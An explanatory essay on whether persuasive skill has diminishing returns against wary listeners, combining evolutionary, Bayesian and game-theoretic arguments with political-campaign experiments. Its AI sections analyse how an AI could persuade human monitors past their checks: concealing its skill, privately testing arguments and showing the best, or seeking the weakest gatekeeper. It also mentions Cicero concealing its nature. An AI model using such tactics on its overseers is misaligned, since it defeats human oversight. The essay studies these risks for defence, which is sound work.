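# Do returns to persuasive skill diminish against wary listeners, and what does the answer mean for AI?

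## What would it mean for persuasive skill to have diminishing returns?

Persuasion is the attempt to change what another person thinks or does by communicating with them. Advertisers, canvassers, negotiators and fraudsters all practise it, and recently so do conversational AI systems. Researchers in psychology, economics and political science have spent more than a century measuring how well it works, but much of their research concerns ordinary listeners with no strong reason to refuse. Wary listeners, who know or suspect that the speaker wants to influence them and have reason to resist, are a harder case. If wariness limits what any speaker can achieve, these listeners stay fairly safe however clever the argument, but if a good enough speaker can always win them over, wariness protects them only until persuaders become skilled enough.

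Persuasive skill is whatever lets one speaker change more minds than another, given the same listeners, time and case to argue. A canvasser who gets an hour on the doorstep will probably beat one who gets a minute, but we can't infer from this that the first is more skilled. Writing speed does count as skill, because a faster writer can fit more argument into the same ten minutes. *A Framework for the Study of Persuasion* (Druckman 2021) divides the subject into speakers and receivers, treatments (topic, content and medium) and outcomes. Skill belongs to the speaker, and a study can isolate it only by holding the other conditions constant.

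Returns to persuasive skill diminish when each additional unit of skill adds less persuasion than the one before. A stronger claim is that there is a ceiling, a success rate that no amount of skill can exceed with a given listener. No success rate can exceed 100%, so a ceiling is interesting only if it is well below that.

### What counts as persuasion

Worthington, in *What is Persuasion?*, sets out five features that the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe finds in clear cases: the attempt succeeds, the speaker intends to influence the listener, the listener has some freedom, the influence works through communication, and the listener's state of mind changes. Freedom separates persuasion from coercion, though the border is blurry. A student who talks a roommate into lending a textbook has persuaded her, but if the student threatens to evict her unless she lends it, Worthington treats the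 case as borderline.

Money can also be mistaken for persuasive skill. In *Persuasion*, the economists DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009) count only influence through messages, leaving out payment and force. An episode on Manifold, a play-money prediction site, shows a reason to leave out payment. In *my brush with superhuman persuasion*, a writer for the site describes opening a market on whether its users could talk him into resolving it "yes", and promising to try very hard to resolve it "no". He gave in after a month of arguments, threats and jokes. Users had also pledged about $4,000 to charities, though he thought roughly half of that might have gone there anyway. Skill may have overcome his wariness, since he knew what the users were trying to do and had publicly committed himself, but a rich and clumsy persuader could perhaps have bought the same result.

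A persuader can also win without arguing better by hiding who is speaking. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) describes Cicero, an AI system that Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game of private negotiation. Cicero came first in an online tournament against 21 people, who learned only afterwards that one of their opponents was a machine. Diplomacy players expect every opponent to try to persuade them, so they were already wary, but they didn't know to be wary of an AI. Some of Cicero's success may have depended on their not knowing, and an AI that has to disclose what it is can't count on the same advantage.

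Lies and tricks within the conversation are harder to set aside. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) treats manipulation as the part of persuasion that gets around a person's capacity to reason, with deception as a special case. Rational persuasion gives the listener facts and reasons that can survive scrutiny. The distinction matters a great deal morally but less for returns to skill, since a wary listener has to withstand both, so both count as skill here. In experiments with 10,101 crowd workers in three countries, Akbulut and colleagues also found that how often a model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour.

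### Four things that "wary" can mean

A listener may be forewarned, already opposed, well informed, or bound by a procedure. These conditions often occur together, but they protect people in different ways, and an experiment on one may provide little evidence about the others.

Forewarning means telling listeners beforehand that someone will try to persuade them. Fransen, Smit and Verlegh (2015), in *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, report that it encourages people to argue back in their heads, and that it works better when some time passes between the warning and the message, because people can use that time to prepare. Barnes, in *Risks from AI persuasion*, proposes a demanding test with a forewarned listener. A person is told that they are about to talk to an AI that can fake videos and may be lying to them, and they can then talk to it for as long as they like. The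 AI counts as highly persuasive if, about half the time, the person comes away trusting it more than their other sources of information for the next few days.

Opposition describes where a listener starts, but it is easily mistaken for an inability to be moved. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2019) argues that people on all sides respond to persuasive information by moving in the same direction and by about the same amount, so an opponent may shift and still be an opponent. Fransen and colleagues point out that a person who does not move may have resisted the message or may simply have heard a bad one. Because only resistance counts as wariness, a lack of movement does not by itself show that a listener is wary.

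Knowledge of the subject works differently from prior attitude. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately among paid volunteers, who had no duty to resist persuasion. AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points on a 100-point scale among people relatively unfavourable to the policy under discussion and 3.7 points among people relatively favourable to it, perhaps partly because the favourable group had less room to move. The lead was 7.0 points among less informed people and 5.4 among better informed people. These figures compare AI with human persuaders, so they don't show how far each group moved in total. But since the lead was larger among opposed people and smaller among informed people, neither trait is a good substitute for the other.

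A listener bound by a procedure may be convinced and still refuse. For example, a bank clerk may believe a customer's story but be unable to release a payment without a second signature. Scott Alexander's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* explains the reasoning behind this kind of wariness. If false arguments in some field sound as convincing to you as true ones, an argument's being convincing is no evidence that it is true, so you should keep your prior belief. Alexander's example is medicine, where responsible doctors don't act on a plausible new finding until it has passed further studies and reviews. More eloquence won't move a doctor who keeps to that rule, so the speaker would have to corrupt the studies or get the doctor to break the rule.

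### How researchers measure success

The most common measure in experiments on AI persuasion is the shift in attitude. Hackenburg and colleagues asked people to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had them chat with a persuader, and asked again. They then compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had chatted about something unrelated to politics. The difference between the two groups' average ratings is the shift, in percentage points (pp). A shift of 5 pp could mean that everyone moved five points or that one person in ten moved fifty. Which of these happened matters a lot to a persuader who needs one particular official to say yes.

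The share of people converted comes closer to what that persuader wants to know. DellaVigna and Gentzkow use a version that they call the persuasion rate:

f = 100 × (yT − yC) / (eT − eC) × 1 / (1 − y0)

Here yT and yC are the shares of the treatment and control groups that do what the persuader wants, eT and eC are the shares that received the message, and y0 is the share that would have done it without the message. Suppose a mailing reaches 10% of the treatment group and nobody in the control group, and raises turnout by 1 percentage point. If 80% of people would have voted anyway, the rate is 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.2), or 50%, which means the mailing persuaded half of the recipients who would not otherwise have voted. An effect that is small across the whole treatment group can therefore be large among the people the message could have persuaded.

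A third measure is whether people take an action that demands something of them, and this doesn't simply follow their attitudes. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI systems urge paid participants in the UK to sign real petitions, and counted only those who entered a name and email address and submitted the form. Signing rose by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other. But the versions of the AI that moved opinions most did not get the most signatures; the correlations between the two effects were 0.05 and 0.18, neither distinguishable from zero. Opinion moved mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. This makes it harder to predict how a reluctant official will behave, because giving approval is an action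 and the official does not already support the request.

Persuasion also has to last long enough to matter. Kalla and Broockman find that even when a campaign seems to win voters over early in a race, those voters have often forgotten the effort by Election Day. How long an effect must last depends on the request. Early campaigning has to hold for months to win a vote in November, while someone who wants a guard to open a door needs the effect to last only about a minute.

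### Three curves

Skill could relate to success with a wary listener in at least three ways. It could offset resistance, so that persuading a wary listener just requires a more skilled speaker. Wariness could cap success, so that beyond some point more skill doesn't help. Or visible skill could arouse suspicion and make the listener harder to persuade.

To illustrate the difference, take a hypothetical listener who yields to an average speaker 1% of the time, or at odds of 1 to 99. On the offset curve, suppose each unit of skill multiplies those odds by 2.72 (the mathematical constant *e*, chosen for convenience).

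For the ceiling curve, suppose that on 95 occasions out of 100 nothing the speaker says makes a difference, perhaps because a rule forbids the request. On the other five, the average speaker succeeds one time in five, which again gives 1% overall. Skill multiplies the odds by 2.72 as before, but only on those five occasions.

On the backfire curve, skill helps as much as it does on the offset curve, but suspicion grows with the square of skill, so *s* units of skill multiply the original odds by *e* to the power *s* − *s*²/4.

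| Units of skill above average | Skill offsets resistance | Ceiling of 5% | Visible skill backfires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| 2 | 6.9% | 3.2% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 17% | 4.2% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 60% | 4.9% | 0.3% |

*Illustrative figures, not estimates from any study.*

On the offset curve, returns increase until the speaker succeeds half the time, and then they start to shrink. The first unit of skill adds 1.7 points, the second 4.3 and the third 9.9. With the 5% ceiling, returns start to shrink at a success rate of 2.5%. Returns eventually diminish on both curves, so the practical disagreement is about the success rate at which this begins.

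The backfire curve has some support in research on consumers. Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, proposed that people learn about persuaders' goals and tactics and use that knowledge to cope with them. Spotting a tactic changes what it means, so a viewer who knows why there is a puppy in an advertisement sees it as a device. Pressure can also produce what Fransen and colleagues call boomerang effects, in which people move away from the speaker's position. Eisend and Tarrahi (2021), in *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace*, pooled the later studies and report that such knowledge mostly makes people judge marketers less favourably, though results vary considerably. The backfire curve is weakest in its assumption that skill is visible. Concealing technique is also a skill, and a persuader good enough at it might follow the offset curve instead.

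In the top rows of the table, the three columns differ by about a tenth of a point at half a unit of skill and by less than a point at one unit, a gap that only a very large experiment could detect. Nobody knows how many of these units separate an ordinary speaker from the best human one. If it is about one, even a perfect record of human persuasion would fit all three curves. Small effects therefore cannot prove that a ceiling exists. They can result from little exposure, little skill or a stubborn audience. Barnes notes that studies of propaganda and misinformation tend to find small effects, such as 1 or 2 points of vote share, but that the exposure was small too, often a few minutes of television a week.

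Even a curve that really does flatten may reflect a limit of the task rather than of the listeners. Bocconi University, in an account of experiments with language models of different sizes, describes diminishing returns to making a model bigger. It attributes them to the best models having already mastered the task, which was to write a readable and relevant 200-word argument. The listeners might still have been open to much more persuasion.

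### Why the question matters for AI

Developers, employers and regulators rely on people to check what AI systems do. A gatekeeper is a person who can grant or refuse what a persuader wants, and a human monitor is a gatekeeper who checks an AI system's work, claims or requests. AI already out-persuades champion debaters in text, so a monitor may soon face an AI system that argues better than any colleague. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues warn that a system with its own aims could use persuasion on the people who audit it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists evading oversight among the possible harms of manipulation.

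People checking AI systems have already had trouble with much weaker ones. In 2022 Google assigned an engineer, Blake Lemoine, to investigate whether its conversational model LaMDA used discriminatory language. Lemoine came to believe that the model was sentient, and Burtell and Woodside point out that Google had never intended it to convince him of this. More recently, consultants at Boston Consulting Group tried to validate a language model's advice on a business case. MIT Sloan reports that the more they challenged the model's original answer, the more forceful its arguments for that answer became, even when the answer was wrong.

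Monitors also handle requests in bulk, so even a low success rate can let many bad requests through. Suppose the invented listener above is a monitor who receives a thousand requests that ought to be refused. An average persuader gets ten of them through. A persuader three units better gets about 170 through if skill offsets wariness, and about 42 under the 5% ceiling. Forty-two is much better than 170, but it would still be far too many if the requests were for access to a payment system. A ceiling would have to be very low before anyone could rely on the monitor's wariness alone.

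## Why might a wary listener be hard to persuade, whatever the speaker's skill?

Small effects can't prove that persuasion has a ceiling, so the case for one rests largely on theory. Biologists argue that our ancestors lived among manipulators and should have passed on some resistance to manipulation. Economists argue that a listener who knows what a speaker wants can correct for that motive, however skilled the speaker is. Each argument holds only under certain conditions, and whether wariness can protect people from a skilled AI depends mostly on whether ordinary people meet those conditions.

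### Why evolution might have made us hard to fool

The zoologists John Krebs and Richard Dawkins made an influential version of the evolutionary argument in 1984, comparing animal signals to advertising and propaganda, as Noble (1999) recounts in *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*. A dog flees from bared teeth because they usually come before a bite, so a weak dog can scare it off by bluffing. Dogs that see through bluffs then do better, so bluffers have to exaggerate their threats, and the two sides escalate. When both animals want the same thing, neither needs convincing, so Krebs and Dawkins expected signals to shrink to "conspiratorial whispers".

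An arms race does not produce a ceiling, though. If manipulation and resistance grow together, success depends on who is ahead at the time, as in the offset curve. Noble tested the idea with simple models. In one, a signaller can see whether some hidden state is high or low (whether there is food nearby, say) and can send a signal at some loss to itself. The receiver sees only the signal and decides whether to respond. Signalling evolved only when both sides gained from it, and the arms race never started, because a receiver that stands to lose can ignore the signal. This result is much closer to a ceiling, but it depends on the receiver being able to stop listening altogether.

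People learn much of what they know from others, which leaves them open to being misled. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, argue that we cope by checking what we hear, and that the ability to check evolved alongside the ability to communicate. They call these checks epistemic vigilance. Some concern the source (whether the speaker knows the subject and means us well) and others concern the content (whether the claim fits with what we already know). Children as young as three prefer informants who are kind and who have been right before, and by four they can predict that a dishonest informant will tell them something false.

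A wary listener can recognise a speaker's motive more easily than a lie, and the motive alone can be reason to discount what the speaker says. In an example from Sperber and colleagues, you can generally trust Joan about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. They don't claim that people are good at spotting lies, and research finds that even trained observers do badly when they have only a speaker's behaviour to go on, including when the liar is three years old. A skilled speaker can perfect a trustworthy face and manner, but these are less useful against a listener who already knows what the speaker wants.

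Distracting or exhausting listeners may not overcome their vigilance when a claim's falsity would matter to them. In experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, participants read sentences about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. People who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false sentences as true, as if belief came first and doubt took extra effort. But these participants had no reason to be wary or to care what a Monishna was. Sperber and colleagues point to a later experiment with statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", in which the automatic belief disappeared.

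One of Sperber's co-authors, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, rejects the arms-race view. In Reason's *People Are Less Gullible Than You Think*, he compares human communication to an omnivore's diet. Koalas eat only eucalyptus leaves, while rats and humans will try almost anything and so have to watch for poison. He argues that our ancestors likewise responded to a narrow range of signals at first, then became more open and more vigilant together. If he is right, tired or confused people should revert to being stubborn, whereas on the arms-race view they should become gullible. Mercier cites the Korean War, when only 23 of about 4,400 captured Americans chose to go to China with their captors, and he doubts that any of them had really converted. The prisoners were about as wary as listeners can be. However, their captors' methods were crude, and Mercier says that interrogators do better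 by building trust and talking, which is a reason to expect some returns to skill even with a hostile listener.

Mercier makes the case at greater length in his book *Not Born Yesterday*. In a *Book Review* on the site Traditions of Conflict, the reviewer agrees that people are much less gullible than their reputation suggests, but is far less convinced that deception is therefore rare. Liars can still do a good deal of harm to a vigilant population, as long as people benefit from listening on average.

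Barnes applied the evolutionary argument to AI in 2021, drawing on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman. *Risks from AI persuasion* cautiously argues that, because our ancestors gained from manipulating others and from resisting manipulation, there should be few easy ways to make someone change an important action after a short interaction with a party they don't trust. The argument doesn't cover methods that are hard to find, actions that seem unimportant, or a companion someone has talked to every day for months. Barnes gave a 15% chance that AI would be able to pass the demanding test with a forewarned listener at least a year before it could plan strategically over long periods, but called the number "very made-up". Much of the doubt was about timing, so the estimate is weak evidence for a permanent limit.

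We also evolved to deal only with human manipulators. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Mercier for 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, used the comparison with food to challenge him. Tastes that once led people to healthy food now lead them to junk food, and AI could exploit our habits of trust in a similar way. Mercier said he wasn't worried, though he added that he knew little about language models. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (2026) offers a more specific hypothesis, that the training which makes AI systems useful also gives them traits that bypass epistemic vigilance. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that AI can at least persuade people of conspiracy theories, but people who have agreed to a conversation for a study may not be on their guard.

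### How much does a convincing argument prove?

The Bayesian argument starts from the fact that the more often a speaker is convincing when wrong, the less informative their convincing arguments are. It doesn't depend on any claims about our ancestors.

Suppose a listener hears 1,000 claims from the same speaker, of which 100 are true and 900 are false. Before she hears his argument for a claim, she should give the claim a 10% chance of being true. She finds his arguments convincing for 90% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones, which comes to 90 true claims and 270 false ones. A claim whose argument she finds convincing therefore has a 90 in 360 chance of being true, or 25%. Finding the argument convincing multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 90/30, or three, from 1:9 to 3:9.

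Now suppose that the speaker gets better at arguing for false claims, while his record with true ones stays the same.

| How often he convinces her when wrong | True claims that convince her | False claims that convince her | Chance that a convincing claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 30% | 90 | 270 | 25% |
| 60% | 90 | 540 | 14.3% |
| 85% | 90 | 765 | 10.5% |
| 90% | 90 | 810 | 10% |

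*Illustrative figures, not estimates from any study.*

Suppose a speaker's arguments sound convincing 90% of the time when his claim is true and 85% of the time when it is false. They feel as strong as ever to the listener but should hardly change her mind. If the second rate also reaches 90%, she learns nothing from them. If she knows how skilled he is, this skill makes his arguments weaker evidence. But skill at explaining true claims makes him more worth listening to, because it raises only the first rate.

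The same arithmetic limits how many bad claims a speaker can get accepted. Suppose a listener receives 100 good requests and 900 bad ones, and approves a request only when she thinks it is at least 50% likely to be good. If her probabilities are accurate, at least half of the requests she approves must be good. Since only 100 are good, she can't approve more than about 100 bad ones, or 11% of the 900. If she insists on 90% confidence, the limit falls to 11 bad requests, or 1.2%. The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow built a theory of persuasion on this kind of limit in 2011. The limit depends on how many requests are good and how strict the listener is, and skill can't raise it while her probabilities stay accurate.

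To stay accurate, a wary listener has to know how often false arguments convince her, which is hard to find out. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander describes discovering a way by accident. He read a book of pseudohistory by Immanuel Velikovsky and found it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and found them obviously correct too, and so on through several more rounds. He stopped going back and forth when he read other cranks. Several were nearly as convincing as Velikovsky, but their explanations of Noah's Flood were incompatible, so most of them had to be wrong. In effect, he had measured how easily a false theory of ancient history could convince him, using a comparison that someone who hears only one persuader can't make.

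### What can a listener infer from silence?

A listener can also protect herself by thinking about what the speaker has left out. Economists study this with disclosure games, in which a speaker with a stake in the outcome can reveal or withhold evidence but cannot fake it.

Suppose each seller of a used car has an inspection report scoring it from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. If buyers treat a car without a report as average and offer the price of a 50, every seller with a score above 50 will show the report. The remaining cars then average 25, so sellers with scores above 25 will show their reports too. This continues until only the worst cars are offered without a report. Paul Milgrom analysed this kind of unravelling in 1981. A buyer who assumes the worst about anything withheld is right, and ends up knowing as much as if she had read every report, so the seller's skill in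 choosing and presenting evidence doesn't help him.

In 1986 Milgrom and John Roberts extended the analysis to other decisions that rely on information from interested parties. They found that competition between parties with opposed interests can protect a listener who isn't sophisticated enough to be this sceptical on her own.

The full result needs strong assumptions. The listener must be able to check the claims, know which way the speaker wants to push her, and know that the speaker has the evidence. The speaker must also be able to show it with little or no expense or effort. If any of these assumptions fails, skill may start to help the speaker. Suppose half of all sellers never had their cars inspected and can't prove it. A seller who shows no report may now simply not have one, and the buyer's best estimate for a car without a report is about 41. Every seller with a score below 41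 can therefore gain by withholding the report, and the buyer will estimate even a car that scored 10 at about 41. People who check an AI system's work have a similar problem, since they may not be able to tell whether the system missed a flaw or kept quiet about it.

In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied a harder case for the listener, which economists call cheap talk. The speaker can say anything without penalty, and nobody can check it. Suppose an adviser knows how much money a project needs, with any figure from 0 to 100 equally likely, and always wants the listener to spend 10 more than that. If she believed his figures, he would inflate them. In the standard version of the model, the most he can credibly tell her is whether the need is above or below 30, and she spends 65 if it is above and 15 if it is below. If he wants her to spend at least 25 more than the true need, she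 can't learn anything from him and spends 50 whatever he says.

Eloquence makes no difference here either, because the listener responds only to what a speaker with those aims would have reason to say. But she is much worse off than the car buyer, who learns everything. Real requests usually mix the two situations. If an AI coding agent asks for wider access to a computer system because a test fails without it, a human monitor can run the test to check that claim, but the agent's promise about how it will use the access is cheap talk, which the monitor can't verify.

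### How might these defences fail?

All of these models assume that the listener knows a good deal about the speaker. Suppose instead that she thinks he convinces her 30% of the time when he is wrong, when the true rate is 85%. She will give every convincing request a 25% chance of being good, when the correct figure is 10.5%. If she requires a 20% chance, she will approve all 765 of the bad requests that convince her. She would approve none of them if she knew his true skill. A speaker who really had the lower rate would have got only 270 through, so the extra skill helped him a great deal. A listener who judged the speaker's skill accurately and kept the same standard would never approve more than 400 bad requests, whoever was speaking.

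Wariness limits a persuader most when the listener knows how skilled the persuader is. People can learn this about a colleague or a familiar salesman over several years. It is harder to learn about AI systems, because developers replace them often and a new model may argue much better than the one before.

Persistence can have the same effect as hidden skill, because an AI can draft many arguments and try them on many people. Suppose each of five arguments for a false claim has an independent 30% chance of convincing the listener, so that the chance of at least one succeeding is 83%. If she hears all five and remembers the failures, she can allow for them. But if the AI has privately tested them on similar people and shows her only the one that worked best, she may end up 25% confident in the claim when she should be about 12% confident. Practice on this scale is affordable. Barnes calculated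 that $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations at $20 an hour, enough to train a system on what people report believing afterwards.

A persuader can also look for the weakest listener. Suppose that each gatekeeper gives in 5% of the time, whatever the speaker's skill. If any one of 20 gatekeepers can grant the request and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one gives in is 64%. Human campaigns have to pay or recruit someone for each conversation, but Burtell and Woodside expect persuasive AI to need almost no people. The 5% limit for each gatekeeper therefore doesn't hold for the organisation, unless it makes the gatekeepers share what they have heard or requires several of them to agree.

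The listener could refuse every request. That would block all the bad ones, but it would also block all 100 good ones, and an AI system whose requests are never granted is of little use. Alexander sees a similar cost in his own rule of ignoring clever arguments. He thinks that people who never learn the rule are more likely to become terrorists or cranks, but also that only they can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong. Most listeners will settle for a standard somewhere in between, and pressure to get work done may lower it. In the example with 100 good requests, relaxing the standard from 90% to 50% raises the limit on bad approvals from 11 to 100, and relaxing it to 20% raises the limit to 400, even if the persuader's skill stays the same.

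### Could an AI recruit people no cult leader could?

The blogger nostalgebraist and Scott Alexander have argued about the ceiling on persuasive skill, using cult leaders as their measure of human ability. Nostalgebraist could imagine an AI becoming as good a recruiter as L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology. He was sceptical that one could become a "super-Hubbard" who could attract even people normally very disinclined to join cults. The best cult leaders in history might already be about as good as possible.

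Alexander replied that the burden of proof lies with anyone who thinks a quantity can't go beyond the most extreme value observed so far. Socrates, for example, might have concluded from the weather in Athens that nothing could get colder than about 40°F. Physicists later found a lowest possible temperature, but they had careful experiments and a theory to justify the figure.

The comparison is fair as far as the historical record goes. Most people who meet a cult recruiter never join, but this could be because wariness limits what any recruiter can do or because no recruiter has yet been skilled enough. The economists' models supply the kind of theory Alexander asks for. But the limit they place on persuasion assumes that the listener knows how skilled the speaker is, and the target of a super-Hubbard would probably never have met anything like it.

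Alexander also denied that Hubbard marks the top of the human range. Above him he placed Hitler, who joined a party of 55 members and was dictator of Germany within about 15 years, and above Hitler he placed Muhammad, whom he called a genius at creating movements but did not accuse of manipulation. These examples suggest that Hubbard is a poor upper limit, but they are weaker evidence about reluctant listeners, because a leader can gather millions of followers by winning over the more willing part of every crowd, and both men eventually had armies. Alexander's most relevant evidence is a set of stories about people who hated Hitler, went to a speech or two out of curiosity, and ended up pledging their lives to the cause. If the stories are true, a skilled speaker did persuade some hostile listeners, but nobody counted the ones he failed to persuade.

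## How much do skilled political campaigns move voters?

Experiments with political campaigns are good evidence of what skilled persuaders can do, because campaigns employ professionals and spend heavily, and researchers count the people who weren't persuaded as well as those who were. The voters in these experiments are moderately wary. They know that canvassing and advertisements are meant to win their votes, and many already prefer the other side, but nobody has warned them about particular tactics, and a wrong choice would do each of them little harm.

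### How often does a campaign change someone's vote?

Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 field experiments on American campaigns with nine of their own. Their best estimate is that mail, phone calls and canvassing have no effect on which candidate people choose in a general election. From the 40 earlier experiments, their best guess is that contact in the last two months of a campaign persuades about one voter in 800. The most optimistic figure they think the evidence allows is one in 175.

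For their own experiments, the researchers worked with Working America, a national canvassing organisation. It first recruited voters to an online survey on many subjects, so that few would connect the survey with a later visit. Canvassers then used either a persuasive script or an unrelated one, chosen at random, and the researchers compared only people who had answered the door. When they pooled these results with earlier ones on personal contact, the average effect was 0.58 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.50 to 1.66. An effect near the top of that range could decide a close election, even though it would move very few voters.

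Random assignment rules out an old explanation for such small effects, that rival campaigns are both persuasive and cancel each other out. Suppose a Democratic group visits 1,000 voters chosen at random from a list of 2,000, and the Republicans respond by sending mail. The Republicans don't know whom the Democrats visited, so their mail reaches both halves of the list about equally. If the visits had worked, the visited half would still be more Democratic than the other half.

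Random assignment can't rule out saturation, where voters have already heard so much that one more message makes no difference. Kalla and Broockman doubt that too many visits caused saturation, because most of the voters they studied had received no other persuasive visit at home. But they think the voters had already learned most of what they cared to know from months of news coverage.

Bad canvassing can't explain the result either. In 2015 the same organisation canvassed before Philadelphia's Democratic primary for mayor and raised support for its candidate by about 11 points, nearly three times the average in other primary experiments. All the candidates in a primary belong to one party, so voters can't choose by party label. Campaigns also had clear effects on ballot measures, where people vote on a policy that has no party label.

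Campaigns could also persuade voters in general elections if they reached them early, but the effect didn't last. Four experiments measured the effect of a campaign more than once.

| Campaign | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured later | Same method close to the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislature | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Television, governor | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
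| Canvassing, Ohio senator | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Canvassing, state legislature | 5.8 | 1.9 | not tested |

*Approximate effects in percentage points, from Kalla and Broockman. Only the effects in the first column are clearly different from zero.*

The Ohio canvassers' skill presumably changed little between August and October, but by October the voters had heard more about the candidates and were closer to a decision.

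A few campaigns did persuade people late in a general election, after putting unusual effort into finding voters they could persuade. Before Oregon's 2008 Senate election, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters and then wrote only to those who shared its position. Many of them didn't know that the Republican senator did not consistently support abortion rights, and the letters shifted the vote among recipients by about 4 points. Working America used early experiments in 2016 to learn whom it could persuade. Kalla and Broockman report that in one state this method gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polling and intuition. They caution that the few late successes could be statistical flukes. Even if the gains are real, they came largely from choosing people who were easier to persuade rather than from greater skill.

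Most of these experiments measure the effect of a single contact, and many effects too small to detect might still add up. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, tested something closer to a whole campaign. They removed all political ads from the feeds of randomly chosen users for the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election. Facebook users who kept the ads saw an average of 132. Removing the ads had no detectable effect on turnout or opinions of the candidates, and the researchers ruled out a change in Trump's favourability of more than 0.024 standard deviations.

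This result is weaker evidence about reluctant listeners than its size suggests. Campaigns showed most of their presidential advertisements to their own supporters. Only about a quarter of those that Allcott and colleagues tracked aimed to persuade anyone, and nearly half asked for money. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) studied a programme that did aim at persuadable voters, with $8.9 million of advertising against Trump over eight months. It found no average effect on turnout, but turnout doesn't measure whether people changed sides.

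### Are voters loyal, or do they already know?

Two explanations fit the pattern of early success and late failure. Voters may reject anything that conflicts with their party loyalty, which strengthens as the election approaches. Or they may be willing to learn but have less left to learn by November.

*When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small* (Broockman and Kalla, 2023) compared these explanations in four survey experiments during the 2020 presidential race, with 113,742 people and 291 messages. Voters knew much more about Trump, who had been in the news every day for four years, than about Biden. If a lack of new information limits persuasion, messages about Biden should have larger effects than messages about Trump. If loyalty limits it, praise for Biden might win back wavering Democrats but should not move Republicans.

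The results mostly supported the information explanation. In *When Information About Candidates Persuades Voters*, an interview with Grossmann (2022), Kalla said that messages for or against Biden moved the vote margin by about 4 points, and messages about Trump by about 1.5. Praise for Biden persuaded some Republicans, and it worked about as well on strong Republicans as on weak ones. Specific messages also worked better than vague ones. The most effective pro-Biden message described his response to Ebola as vice president, whereas many Democratic attacks at the time called Trump bad for democracy without saying how.

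Biden and Trump differ in many ways besides how well voters knew them, so comparing them gives weak evidence at best. The advantage of specific messages is stronger evidence because it appeared for both candidates. But people answered moments after reading, and Kalla doesn't expect effects this large in a real campaign. Baxter-King et al. (2025) found a similar pattern in experiments that tested messages about vaccines and masks on 85,191 people during the Covid-19 pandemic. When factual information worked, it moved supporters of both parties by similar amounts. Endorsements divided people by party, backfired or had no effect.

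If loyalty is the obstacle to persuasion, a more skilled persuader's arguments will win over the uncommitted and then stop working, much as in the ceiling curve. If the obstacle is that campaigns have nothing new to say, a persuader who finds relevant facts that voters haven't heard can move even opponents, and returns diminish only as those facts run out. Kalla doesn't claim that information explains everything, and party labels clearly matter. But insofar as information does matter, human monitors have reason to worry, because they may know almost nothing about a piece of work except what the AI system has reported. That would make them more like voters hearing about Biden than voters hearing about Trump.

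### How much better is a good advertisement than a bad one?

To learn about skill, researchers have to compare better and worse messages with each other, and not only with no message at all.

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested campaign advertisements during the 2016 presidential race for *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*. In each of 29 weeks, they showed people current campaign advertisements or, for comparison, one for car insurance. Across 59 experiments with 49 advertisements and 34,000 people, the average advertisement changed voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. The effects had an estimated standard deviation of 2 points across experiments, but the researchers couldn't rule out that all the advertisements worked equally well. Attack advertisements worked about as well as positive ones, and Democrats,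 Republicans and independents responded by similar amounts.

A larger set of tests gives a more precise estimate. In 2018 and 2020, Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns hired the technology company Swayable to test 617 video advertisements before they were broadcast. More than 500,000 people took part, rating how likely they were to vote for a candidate on a scale that can be converted to 0–100. The figures below account for random error in each test.

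| Elections | Average effect | Standard deviation | A poor advertisement | A good advertisement | An excellent advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, below president | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 3.8 | 5.3 |
| 2020, below president | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 2020, president | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.4 |

*Effects in points. "Poor" and "good" mean one standard deviation below and above the average, and "excellent" means two above.*

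A good advertisement was at least twice as effective as a poor one in all three sets of elections, a large advantage for a campaign that has to reach millions of people. But even an excellent one moved presidential voters by less than 2 points immediately after they watched it. Nickerson and Rogers (2020) argue in *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think* that such experiments probably overstate what campaigns achieve, because they isolate one message from the noise of real politics.

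An improvement of one standard deviation added 1.5 points in the 2018 races but only 0.3 in the presidential race, where voters already knew a lot about at least one candidate. This comparison is rough because the surveys changed between the two years, but it fits the information explanation, that a better message may have less effect on people who have little left to learn.

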